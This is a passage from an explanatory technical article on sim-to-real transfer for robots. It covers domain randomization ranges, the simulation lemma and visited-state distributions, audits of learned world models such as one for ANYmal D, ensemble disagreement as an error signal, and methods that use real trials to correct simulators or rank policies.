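The study reports no success rates or numbers of trials, and it tested only one type of robot, so it can't show how large the benefit is. One percent of maximum torque seems small for an effect that makes a robot fall, but the researchers measured it on an unloaded motor, and gear friction usually grows with load. The comparison is still informative because the robot fell under one kind of randomization and climbed stairs under the other. Hu and colleagues think the learned motor model failed on stairs because its data came only from walking backward on flat ground.

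### The cost of wide ranges

Randomizing everything over very wide ranges can make policies more cautious and reduce their performance. On the track, lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.2 added 2.2 seconds to every lap, although the real road had not changed. In simulation, EPOpt's policies similarly performed better at low friction but scored lower at the manufacturer's values. Hu and colleagues warn that excessive randomization also makes training harder and can worsen the resulting policy. According to Jakobi, too much variation can prevent reliable controllers from evolving.

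The theory by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When parameters vary continuously, 1/p replaces M, the number of simulators in the short proof, where p is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters divides p by about 1,000 and loosens that part of the bound by the same factor.

Engineers usually choose the ranges by experience and trial and error. *Crossing the Gap* (2020) argues that reports of some of the best-known successes understate how much work went into adjusting simulation parameters for each task. Vuong and colleagues tested the effect of the choice by training simulated walking and hopping robots in one simulator and scoring them in another, without using a real robot. Compared with default ranges, ranges tuned to the second simulator raised the average score by 102 percent for the hopper and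 80 percent for the walker. The defaults were crude, with the same variance for every mass, damping coefficient and gravity setting, so the gain over ranges chosen by an experienced engineer would probably have been smaller.

### Tuning the ranges with real trials

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the ranges on real machines. Their algorithm, BayRn, starts with five randomly chosen settings for the averages and variances of the parameters. It trains a policy for each setting and runs it five times on the real machine. A Gaussian process then estimates how the real score depends on the settings, and the uncertainty of that estimate. BayRn picks the settings with the largest expected improvement, trains a new policy, tests it and updates the estimate. It repeats this up to 15 times, so a finished policy needs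 at most about 100 real trials.

BayRn uses only the scores from the real trials and doesn't fit the simulator to the recorded motion. It can therefore select parameter values that are physically wrong but produce good policies, much like the effective masses that compensate for missing friction. It can't add a term that is missing from the simulator's equations.

The researchers tested BayRn on two tasks. In one, a motor swings up a pendulum and balances it. In the other, a robot arm flicks a ball on a 30 cm string into a cup, following a fixed sequence of movements without feedback. They compared BayRn with fixed randomization ranges, with no randomization and, for the pendulum, with SimOpt, which adjusts the ranges until simulated motion resembles recorded motion. For each method and task, they trained 20 policies and ran each five times on real hardware, for a total of 700 trials, not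 counting those used for tuning.

Policies without randomization failed on both machines. On the pendulum, the typical policy from each of the other three methods succeeded, but results with fixed ranges varied much more. SimOpt sometimes chose extreme parameter values. The resulting policy was useless, and its recordings made the next choice worse. On the ball task, BayRn did better than fixed ranges, which sometimes failed unexpectedly. The comparison somewhat favours BayRn, because the researchers drew the fixed settings at random, whereas an engineer would have chosen them carefully. For the pendulum, BayRn's final averages for the masses and lengths were all within 10 percent of the manufacturer's values.

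### Softer hardware

Changing the robot can also make a simulator error less harmful. If a table is 6 mm higher than the policy expects, a gripper that gives by 0.1 mm per newton presses on it with 60 newtons, while one that gives by 1 mm per newton presses with only 6. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports training a policy with domain randomization in a simulator that treated the gripper as rigid, then running it on a real robot with a compliant gripper, one that yields under force. The simulator deliberately left out compliance because compliance makes contact errors smaller.

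With the table raised by 6 mm, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7 percent of attempts and the compliant one in 63.3 percent. Safety stops, in which the robot halts to prevent damage, fell from 53.3 percent with the rigid gripper to 16.7 percent with the compliant one. These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If that was the sample size, the drop in safety stops is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for more successful lifts is only borderline.

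## Why accuracy must be measured where the optimizer goes

Randomized physics and compliant grippers make a policy less sensitive to simulator errors, but an engineer still needs to know how large those errors are for the trained policy. The usual test compares the simulator's predictions with recordings of the real system and reports an average error. That average depends on which states the recordings contain. A new policy may spend most of its time in other states, where nobody has checked the simulator.

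### The visited distribution

A policy's visited distribution describes how often it reaches each state. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, define it as

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

Here Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the policy is in state s after t steps, and γ is the discount factor from the score J(π). The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. We can draw a state from this distribution by running the policy, stopping with probability 1 − γ before each step, and taking the state where the run stops. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

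Every policy has two distributions of visited states, one in the simulator and one on the real system. The simulated car circles the track at 12.5 m/s without leaving it, but under the same policy the real car slides off almost at once, so most of the states it visits are beside the track.

### The simulation lemma

An exact formula links the error in a policy's score to its visited distribution. Suppose the simulator and the real system give the same reward for the same state and action, and differ only in how the state changes. Let V̂(s) be the score the policy can expect from state s onwards in the simulator. The one-step error is

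G(s, a) = E[V̂(ŝ′)] − E[V̂(s′)]

where ŝ′ is the next state in the simulator and s′ is the next state on the real system. So G measures a wrong prediction by how much it changes the expected score. Luo and colleagues prove that

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ/(1 − γ) · E[G(s, a)]

The left side is the simulated score minus the real one. The average on the right runs over the states the policy visits in reality and the actions it takes there. The proof switches from one system to the other, one step at a time:

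1. Let Wⱼ be the expected score of a run that follows the real system for j steps and the simulator from then on. W₀ is the simulated score Ĵ, and Wⱼ approaches the real score J as j grows.
2. The runs behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in how they leave the state sⱼ. The simulator computes that step in one run, and the real system takes it in the other. Afterwards both runs continue in the simulator.
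3. The two scores therefore differ by γʲ⁺¹ E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)], where sⱼ is a state the policy reaches on the real system.
4. Adding these differences over all j gives Ĵ − J. The visited distribution gives step j the weight (1 − γ)γʲ, so the sum equals γ/(1 − γ) times the average of G.

We can check the lemma with the car. Suppose the reward at each step is the car's speed while it is on the track and zero once it is off, and γ is 0.9. At 12.5 m/s, the simulated car stays on the track forever and scores 12.5/(1 − 0.9) = 125. The real car slides off during the first step and scores 12.5. Only the starting state contributes to the lemma's score error, because the other states the real car visits are off the track, where the simulator correctly predicts that the car stays. The starting state has a weight of 0.1 in the visited distribution, and G there is 125 − 0 = 125. The score error is therefore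 9 × 0.1 × 125 = 112.5, which equals 125 − 12.5. At 9 m/s, G = 0 in every state the car visits, and both scores are 90.

An error in a simulator's physics matters only if it changes a policy's expected score. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the picture badly but scores every policy correctly. A small error can also change the score a lot, since one degree of error in a robot's tilt may be the difference between a step and a fall. To bound the score error directly from prediction errors, Luo and colleagues have to assume that the expected score changes smoothly with the state, which they call a strong assumption.

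The name "simulation lemma" also refers to an older inequality, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh. Its classic form bounds the score error using the largest prediction error over all states and actions, which is hard to assess in practice, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) adds that the inequality can vastly overestimate the score error. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the simulator assigns 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next states. The classic bound then allows a score error of 99 out of a possible 100, although the true error cannot exceed 50. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the name for the exact formula, with an extra term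 for simulators that also get the rewards wrong.

### A simulator that looks 99 percent accurate

Suppose an engineer tests a simulator on 10,000 recorded states and finds wrong predictions in 100 of them. The simulator looks 99 percent accurate, and a fresh sample from the same source would confirm it. The optimizer then produces a policy that spends half its time in the kinds of state the simulator gets wrong. If each wrong prediction overrates the next state by 1 point and γ is 0.99, the lemma gives:

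| | Policy that made the recording | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time in mispredicted states | 1% | 50% |
| Average one-step error | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Simulated score too high by | 0.99 | 49.5 |

The new policy meets fifty times the recorded error rate, although the simulator has not changed.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build this ratio into a guarantee. Let c(π) be the largest factor by which a policy π visits any state and action more often than the recording does. If the optimizer finds the best policy π̂ for the learned model, the real cost of π̂ exceeds that of any other policy π′ by at most

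½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

where ε is the average prediction error on the recording and H is a constant that depends on γ and the range of costs. Ross and Bagnell show that in some cases the loss is exactly this large. If π̂ visits a state that the recording never contains, c(π̂) is infinite, and a small error on the recording guarantees nothing.

More recordings from the same source reduce the part of ε that comes from having too few data, but they don't change c(π̂). Recording every state equally often keeps the ratio finite, but it can still be very large. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million combinations, so a policy that spends half its time in one of them has a ratio of 500,000. Ross and Bagnell instead propose collecting new data with each new policy.

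They also explain why large ratios are likely. A model fitted to little data in some region may badly underestimate the cost there, and the optimizer then favours policies that visit that region. If the model overestimates the cost, the optimizer avoids the region and nobody notices the error, as with the car simulator whose friction coefficient was too low.

An engineer can limit the problem by keeping the new policy close to the one that made the recording. Luo and colleagues prove that the error measured on the recording then still limits the score error, apart from an added term proportional to the difference between the two policies. But when γ is 0.99, that term includes a factor of almost 20,000, so the guarantee covers only tiny policy changes. The bound is probably looser than necessary, since they could drop the restriction in their experiments.

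Dann and colleagues recommend weighting a simulator's errors by how often the policies of interest visit each state, and judging the simulator by the policy whose score it gets most wrong. This is more demanding than checking a few known policies. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. Ranking five given policies requires accuracy only in the states those five visit, while an optimizer may try thousands of other policies.

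### Other actions in the same states

The average in the lemma covers actions as well as states, so a simulator can also fail in familiar states when the policy takes a new action. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether learned simulators predict the effects of actions. Vakalis applied different motor pulses to a simulated running robot from the same starting state, then compared the resulting changes in its speed five steps later with those the learned simulators predicted.

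In three networks of one design, the robot's current speed could be read from the internal state with an R² of about 0.6. But their predictions of how a pulse would change that speed had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, where always predicting no effect would score 0. A general measure of prediction error would have missed this, because the predicted change in the internal state as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, and only the small part that encoded speed was wrong. Five networks of another design did not fail this badly. Such a failure would be serious for an optimizer, which chooses between actions by comparing their predicted effects.

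### Walking policies for ANYmal D

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, followed one learned simulator, the Robotic World Model, from its training data to the policies trained inside it. The model is a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. It predicts the robot's state a fiftieth of a second ahead from the last 32 states and motor commands, then continues from its own predictions. Its developers released their code, one trained network and a recording of 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new simulators on the recording.

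The rebuilt simulators were accurate on parts of the recording that Singh had kept out of training. With the developers' training method, joint angles were off by about 3.4 degrees over two seconds. Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators and in the released network, and tested them in a conventional physics simulation of the robot.

| | Rebuilt simulators | Released network |
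|---|---|---|
| Score in the learned simulator | 3.79 to 5.13 | 2.07 |
| Falls in the physics test | 80 of 80 episodes | 8 of 80 episodes |
| Distance from the data, relative to the developers' own policy | 6.6 to 7.9 times | 1.9 times |

The policies with the higher simulated scores were the ones that always fell. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2 percent of the imagined episodes (one in 512) ended in a fall. The recording contains no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. Training had therefore rewarded motions that would topple the robot.

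The inability to predict falls is only part of the explanation. The released network also predicted none of the eight falls of its own policy, but that policy stayed much closer to the data and usually kept walking. The lemma would lead us to expect this, since an error has little effect if the policy rarely reaches the states where it occurs. The released network's advantage was smaller in a later test, in which two more policies trained inside it fell in 31 and 35 percent of episodes.

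Other learned simulators also make failure look less likely than it is. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran robot policies inside seven of them and compared the results with a reference simulation. It looked for pairs of scenes that differed only slightly, such as in the position of an object, but in which a policy's success rate dropped from one to the other. In 95.2 percent of the tests on one set of two-armed tasks, the learned simulators understated the drop. Some understatement was inevitable because the study selected pairs with a clear drop, which even a simulator that responded at random would often miss. But the best policies often operate near such boundaries between success and failure, as the car does at the limit of its grip, so a simulator that misplaces those boundaries is a poor guide for an optimizer.

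### Better predictions, worse policies

Singh next trained the released network slightly further on motion from the physics test, saving copies along the way. Singh then used 18 of these copies as simulators, training two or three new policies in each. On recordings of the developers' policy walking in the physics test, all 18 predicted the motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original network did. Yet 13 of them failed as simulators, meaning that most of the policies trained in them scored below 0.15 on a measure of walking. On this measure, the developers' policy scores 0.94 and standing still scores 0.07. The three copies with the lowest one-step error were all among the 13 that failed.

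The error measurements covered only states that the developers' policy visits. This may be why they did not predict the failures, but there are other possible reasons. Only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original at 100 steps, the length of the imagined runs in policy training. The network also has five separate outputs, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when they disagree. In most of the copies the outputs disagreed more than in the original, and the larger penalty may have kept the policy from learning to walk. Singh has not tested this explanation and says that the cause is unknown. The 18 copies show that better accuracy on recordings does not guarantee better policies, but not that the choice of measured states is the reason.

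Singh got better results by running the developers' own policy inside each copy and measuring how well it followed its walking commands. The resulting ranking of the original and its 18 copies had a correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of their policies. Unlike a comparison with fixed recordings, this test lets the policy respond to the simulator's errors. But it requires a policy that already works, and it may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the original network.

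The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh tested nothing on hardware, using a hand-built physics model in place of a real robot, and even the released recording came from a simulator. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that physics model, so the test can hardly explain 80 falls out of 80. A real robot might still rank the less extreme policies differently. Singh trained the policies only briefly, all 18 copies came from one network, and the main statistical comparisons of the checks were inconclusive.

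*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on a simulated navigation task. An ensemble of learned networks had a squared error of about 0.90 over ten steps, compared with about 1.18 for another type of learned model. But planning with the ensemble led to collisions in 38 percent of episodes, compared with 16 to 18 percent for the less accurate model.

### Distance from the data

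Before running a policy on hardware, an engineer can check whether it has left the conditions where the simulator was tested. The simplest way is to measure how far the policy's states and actions are from the recorded ones. A program can divide each variable by its typical spread in the recording, then find the recorded state and action nearest to each one the policy visits. This check would have flagged Singh's failed policies, and it would also flag a car at 12.5 m/s if all the recordings were at 9 m/s. The commands can be checked even before training. Only 12.8 percent of the walking commands that Singh used to train policies were close to any command in the recording.

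A simulator can still be accurate far from the recorded data. A physics engine with the right friction law and coefficient will predict the car's motion correctly at speeds nobody has recorded. Neural networks have fewer built-in laws, so a large distance from the data is a more serious warning for them.

A small distance from the recordings is weak evidence too, because it covers only the variables in the state. Suppose the recordings come from a dry road and rain then lowers the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3. At 9 m/s the car needs 0.41 to stay on the road, so it slides off, although its starting position, speed and steering match the recordings. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) makes the same point about robots that see through a camera, since a change in friction leaves the image unchanged.

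### Disagreement among models

Another common check is to train several networks on the same data with different random starting weights and compare their predictions. The predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so a wide spread suggests that the policy has reached unfamiliar states.

*MOPO* (2020) shows how an optimizer could use such a signal safely. It starts from a mirror image of the simulation lemma, which averages over the states the policy visits in the simulator and values each next state by the real score it leads to. Engineers can sample those states without touching the real system, but they don't know the real scores. *MOPO* therefore assumes an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) that, multiplied by a constant λ, is always at least as large as the one-step error. Training subtracts λu from the reward at every step. If U(π) is the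 total uncertainty a policy π collects in the simulator, the policy π̂ with the highest penalized score satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The outer steps hold because λU is at least as large as the error in each score, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalized score. So π̂ does nearly as well on the real system as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low.

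The guarantee depends on u being large enough wherever the simulator is wrong, and disagreement is often too small. In the released ANYmal network, Singh found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. A single λ cannot correct for this because the factor needed grows during the run. Disagreement is too small partly because the network's five outputs share most of their parameters and so have many of the same errors.

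A penalty that is too large causes a different failure. In a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps of simulated motion, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. During training, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 because the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

The ranking can also fail away from the data, where it matters most. Vakalis measured a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error in states typical of the task, but only 0.027 under random actions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining disagreement with a measure of how well the data covered each state made the ranking worse on new data.

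### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement rises when the physics changes. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, and three networks predict the next camera view in a compressed form. They changed the physics partway through 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run without the change. "Observed error" in the table is the difference between the predicted view and the actual one.

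| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between robot and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse while the networks agreed more closely. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any physical change did.

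The networks were trained on only one set of friction values, so nothing in training required them to learn how friction affects motion. Khan and Šiljak confirmed this by removing all signs of movement from the networks' input, which changed the one-step error by at most a few percent. If three networks don't use information about how the block responds, their predictions of its motion will agree even when all three are wrong. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that adding more varied networks would not help unless they also use information about how objects respond.

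The experiment used one task and three networks, which had much less training than the published model they copied. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training is not the main cause of that failure. In familiar conditions, disagreement among the networks was a reasonable guide to difficulty. Its correlation with position error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that, in another family of learned simulators, disagreement stopped tracking the accumulated error over long imagined runs and the simulators overestimated the reward.

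Checks of internal consistency were no better at detecting errors. Singh tested whether the predicted joint angles changed at the rate implied by the predicted joint speeds, but this distinguished good steps from bad ones only about as well as chance. A wrong prediction can be internally consistent, just as a block's energy can add up correctly when its friction coefficient is wrong. Singh also tried resetting the simulator to the true state whenever the networks disagreed strongly, but resetting it at fixed intervals worked better.

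Large distances and strong disagreement are therefore good reasons to stop and take measurements, but low values of either don't show that the simulator is right. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the observed error was the signal that rose on the slippery floor and after the shove. Calculating this error requires the real outcome, so it can reveal a wrong prediction only after the robot has moved.

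## Testing a simulator against the real system during optimization

Running candidate policies on the real system during the search can reveal errors that show only after the robot has moved, and these errors can guide the optimizer. Real runs are slow and wear out hardware, so researchers try to do few of them. They use the results either to steer the search away from behaviour the simulator gets wrong or to correct the simulator.

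### One robot's gaits, real and simulated

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux found in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that a simulator's reliability can vary greatly from one behaviour to the next. Their four-legged robot had eight motors, each following a sine wave. The legs' resting angle and the size of their swing determined the whole gait. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Ten evolutionary searches in the Bullet engine produced gaits that averaged 1,294 mm in simulation. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

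Because two numbers defined a gait, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one is noisier and seems to have only one. In one corner, gaits that score well in the simulator do very badly on the robot, so a search that ends there produces a gait that fails on hardware. But many gaits in another region travel more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the robot, about as far as gaits tuned by hand.

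Mouret and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality mostly to slipping feet, which the contact model reproduces poorly, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow. A conservation check would have been a poor way to tell where the simulator was accurate.

### Learning where to trust the simulator

The transferability approach accepts the simulator as it is and learns where it can be trusted. A transferability function takes a description of a solution and returns a score for how closely simulation matches reality. For the map, Mouret and colleagues measured the mismatch both as the difference in distance covered and as the difference between the simulated and real paths of the robot's centre. Most robots have far too many possible gaits to test them all, so an algorithm has to estimate the function from a few tests:

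1. Run a population of 40 gaits in the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot, and record the mismatch between the two paths.
3. Estimate the mismatch of every other gait as a weighted average of the measured ones, in which similar gaits count more.
4. Breed the next generation from gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a low estimated mismatch.
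5. After 200 generations, pick the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose transferability exceeds a chosen threshold.

This takes about ten real tests. Step 3 measures similarity by the distance covered, average body height and final heading in the simulated run. Suppose a bouncing gait had a mismatch of 900 and a crawling gait had a mismatch of 50. A new gait is three times as far from the crawl as from the bounce in these features. If the weights fall with the square of that separation, the new gait's estimated mismatch is (9 × 900 + 50)/10 = 815, so the search will tend to drop it.

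Step 4 treats distance and mismatch as separate objectives and favours gaits that no other gait beats on both, so nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh one against the other.

Mouret and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives, running each at least ten times. Its gaits went farthest on the real robot and covered similar distances in simulation. Optimizing directly on the robot did worse, although it used 20 real tests. Improving the best simulated gait with ten steps of local search on the robot helped, but the result was still much worse. Using a statistical model to estimate the real distance from the few tests also gave much worse results, and did not significantly beat direct optimization.

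The researchers' explanation for that last result is that a model that predicts distance has to learn the mechanics of a walking robot from ten tests, whereas a simple rule, such as "high-frequency gaits fail", may be enough to predict a mismatch.

The method found neither the best simulated gait nor the best real one, both of which cover about 1,500 mm. It avoids the simulator's errors without correcting them, and it can miss errors that make the simulator too pessimistic. If the car simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 but the real road has 0.5, a test lap at 12.5 m/s ends off the road and shifts the search to lower speeds. If the simulator uses 0.5 and the road has 0.8, a search that favours good simulated scores is unlikely to test a faster lap. The quadruped was also an easy case, with two parameters and many good gaits, though the team reports similar results for a robot in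 a T-shaped maze.

### Refitting the model after every new policy

Ross and Bagnell use real runs to correct the model. Their method alternates between fitting and optimizing:

1. Start with a first model and compute the best policy for it.
2. Collect new data from the real system. Half comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's demonstrations.
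3. Add the new data to everything collected so far and refit the model.
4. Compute the best policy for the new model and return to step 2.

When an engineer fits a model only once, nobody yet knows which states the new policy π̂ will visit, so the earlier bound includes c(π̂), the mismatch between its visits and the recording. Alternating removes this factor. If each optimization succeeds, the real cost of the best policy in the sequence exceeds that of any other policy π′ by at most

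c(π′) · H · ε

Here ε is each model's average error on the data that its own policy helps to collect, averaged over the rounds. H is the same constant as before, and c(π′) compares π′ with the exploration source. The derivation takes three steps:

1. In any round, the extra cost is at most ½H times the sum of two errors: the model's error where the current policy goes, E₁, and its error where π′ goes.
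2. The second error is at most c(π′) · E₂, where E₂ is the model's error on the exploration source.
3. Half the new data comes from each source, so its average error is ½(E₁ + E₂). Since c(π′) is at least 1, ½(E₁ + c(π′) · E₂) is at most c(π′) times that average.

In the earlier example, the new policy visited the mispredicted states 50 times as often as the recording did. If the comparison policy is the one that made the recording, for which c is 1, the bound is 25.5 · H · ε for a single fit and H · ε with alternation at the same ε.

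The guarantee holds only if the exploration source covers the states that good policies visit and some model of the chosen type predicts all the collected data well. The fitting method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. Finding the best policy takes further tests on the real system.

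If the second condition fails, the engineer finds out. Ross and Bagnell point out that their method either finds good policies or reveals that no model of the chosen type fits the data. Suppose the car simulator has an adjustable friction coefficient. On the first real run, at 12.5 m/s, the car slides off the track. The engineer refits the simulator, which lowers the coefficient to 0.5, and the next policy drives at 9.9 m/s. If the simulator instead has no term for an important effect, such as motor delay, refitting leaves an error that no parameter value removes. An engineer who had fitted the simulator only once, to laps at 9 m/s, would have seen neither problem.

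The tests used a simulated helicopter as the real system and linear models as the simulator. In the hovering task, the alternating method worked with all three data sources, while fitting the model only once worked with just one of them. Alternating worked even when the controls had a delay that the linear models could not represent. An older alternating method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled, so the continuing supply of exploration data mattered. These tests could continue after any number of simulated crashes, but a bad early policy on a real helicopter could destroy it and end the experiment.

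### Correcting a humanoid's ankles

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, carried out one round of such a loop on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 m tall. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements from videos, then ran these policies on the robot and recorded its motion. A second network learned to correct the simulator by changing the motor commands:

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

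The function f is the original simulator, s the robot's state, a the policy's command and Δ the correction that a network learns to add to the command. In training, the simulator starts from a recorded real state and applies the recorded command plus the correction. Training rewards the network when the simulated next state matches the recorded one, and slightly penalizes large corrections. If the real motors are too weak for a jump that works in simulation, the network learns to weaken the simulated leg commands. The researchers then froze the correction, trained the policies further in the corrected simulator and ran them on the real robot without the correction.

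Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to model, and used 100 clips.

The average position error on the real robot fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a one-legged balancing move outside the correction's training data. On hardware, Gao and colleagues compared the new policies only with the original ones, so these results don't show whether the correction works better than ordinary system identification. They compared those two methods in simulation, by replaying motion from one simulator in another. After one second, the replay was off by 81 mm without correction, 78 mm after fitting masses and controller gains, and 38 mm with the learned correction. After a quarter of a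 second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 mm.

A correction to the ankle commands can compensate for many errors unrelated to the ankles, such as incorrect floor friction. The correction is then an effective value, like the cart mass that compensated for missing friction, and may fail on another floor. The team also did not refit the correction after the policies changed.

### Aligning a video simulator with recorded actions

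*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a learned simulator that generates video. The simulator receives a camera image and the robot's next few actions, generates a short video, and continues from its own last frame. These videos can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome, such as an object rising with a gripper that missed it.

To align the simulator with reality, the researchers had it generate video from the same starting image and actions as a recording. They trained another network, the critic, to measure the difference between the generated and recorded videos, using features that reflect motion more than appearance. They then adjusted the simulator to reduce that difference over several consecutive stretches of video. Finally, they froze the simulator and trained a policy inside it by trial and error, using a classifier to identify which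 generated videos showed success.

The result was tested on a real two-armed robot. For each of four tasks, the initial policy was trained on ten demonstrations and then run to produce 80 recordings, including failures. Both the aligned and the unaligned simulator were trained on these recordings, so extra data cannot explain the difference between them. The table shows success rates over 50 real trials for each policy on each task.

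| Task | Initial policy | Trained in the unaligned simulator | Trained in the aligned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a bottle up | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| Putting a pen in a container | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking cups | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Inserting a test tube | 30% | 36% | 46% |
| Average | 31% | 39% | 51% |

With alignment, 102 of 200 trials succeeded, compared with 78 of 200 without it, a gain of 12 percentage points. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.016), but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 2 to 22 points. The trials also tested only these particular policies, and another training run could turn out differently. In a simulated version of the experiment, alignment did better in all three training runs on each of two tasks, by an average of 15 points on one task and 19 on the other.

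Recording failures is important because a policy in training rarely acts like an expert. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six simulators trained on expert demonstrations. All six predicted the robot's motion less accurately for other actions, including those of learned policies, than for expert actions.

Adding failures to the data can also make a learned simulator less optimistic without necessarily making it better at telling good actions from bad. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that, in robot manipulation, new recordings of failures made a simulator less optimistic by 12.4 percentage points but lowered its ratings of successful actions as well as failing ones.

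### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

An engineer choosing among finished policies needs only the right order, not the right scores. The study of robots sliding along walls measured this with a correlation between simulated and real scores. *SimFoundry* (2026) points out that such a correlation does not directly test the ranking. Many recent studies therefore add the mean maximum rank violation:

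MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, over the policies j that the simulator places on the wrong side of policy i

The rank violation is the average, over all policies, of the largest gap in real success rate between a policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 58 percent of real trials. If the simulator swaps the last two, the violation is (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.3 points. If it reverses the whole order, the violation is (22 + 20 + 22)/3 = 21.3 points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that swapping two nearly equal policies matters less than swapping two very different ones.

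Simulators often do well on such tests. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, although most simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success.

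The samples are small, however, and a random ordering of three policies is right one time in six. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found a Kendall's τ of 0.60 between simulated and real rankings of five policies. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties, 0.60 means that eight of ten pairs were right. A random ordering does at least that well 12 percent of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its rankings with real-world rankings on only one task, with three policies, because recreating its scenes in the real world is difficult.

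The real ranking can be uncertain too. In the one comparison that *YUBI-Real2Sim* got wrong, the policies succeeded in 40 and 35 percent of real trials. Detecting a difference that small with 80 percent probability would take roughly 1,500 trials per policy. But the simulator gave the second policy a success rate of 74 percent, far too high whichever policy is better.

A simulator can rank policies well even when its scores are wrong, because an error shared by all policies leaves their order unchanged. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, one running and one walking. A learned simulator ranked the policies with a Kendall's τ of 0.96 for the runner and 0.80 for the walker.

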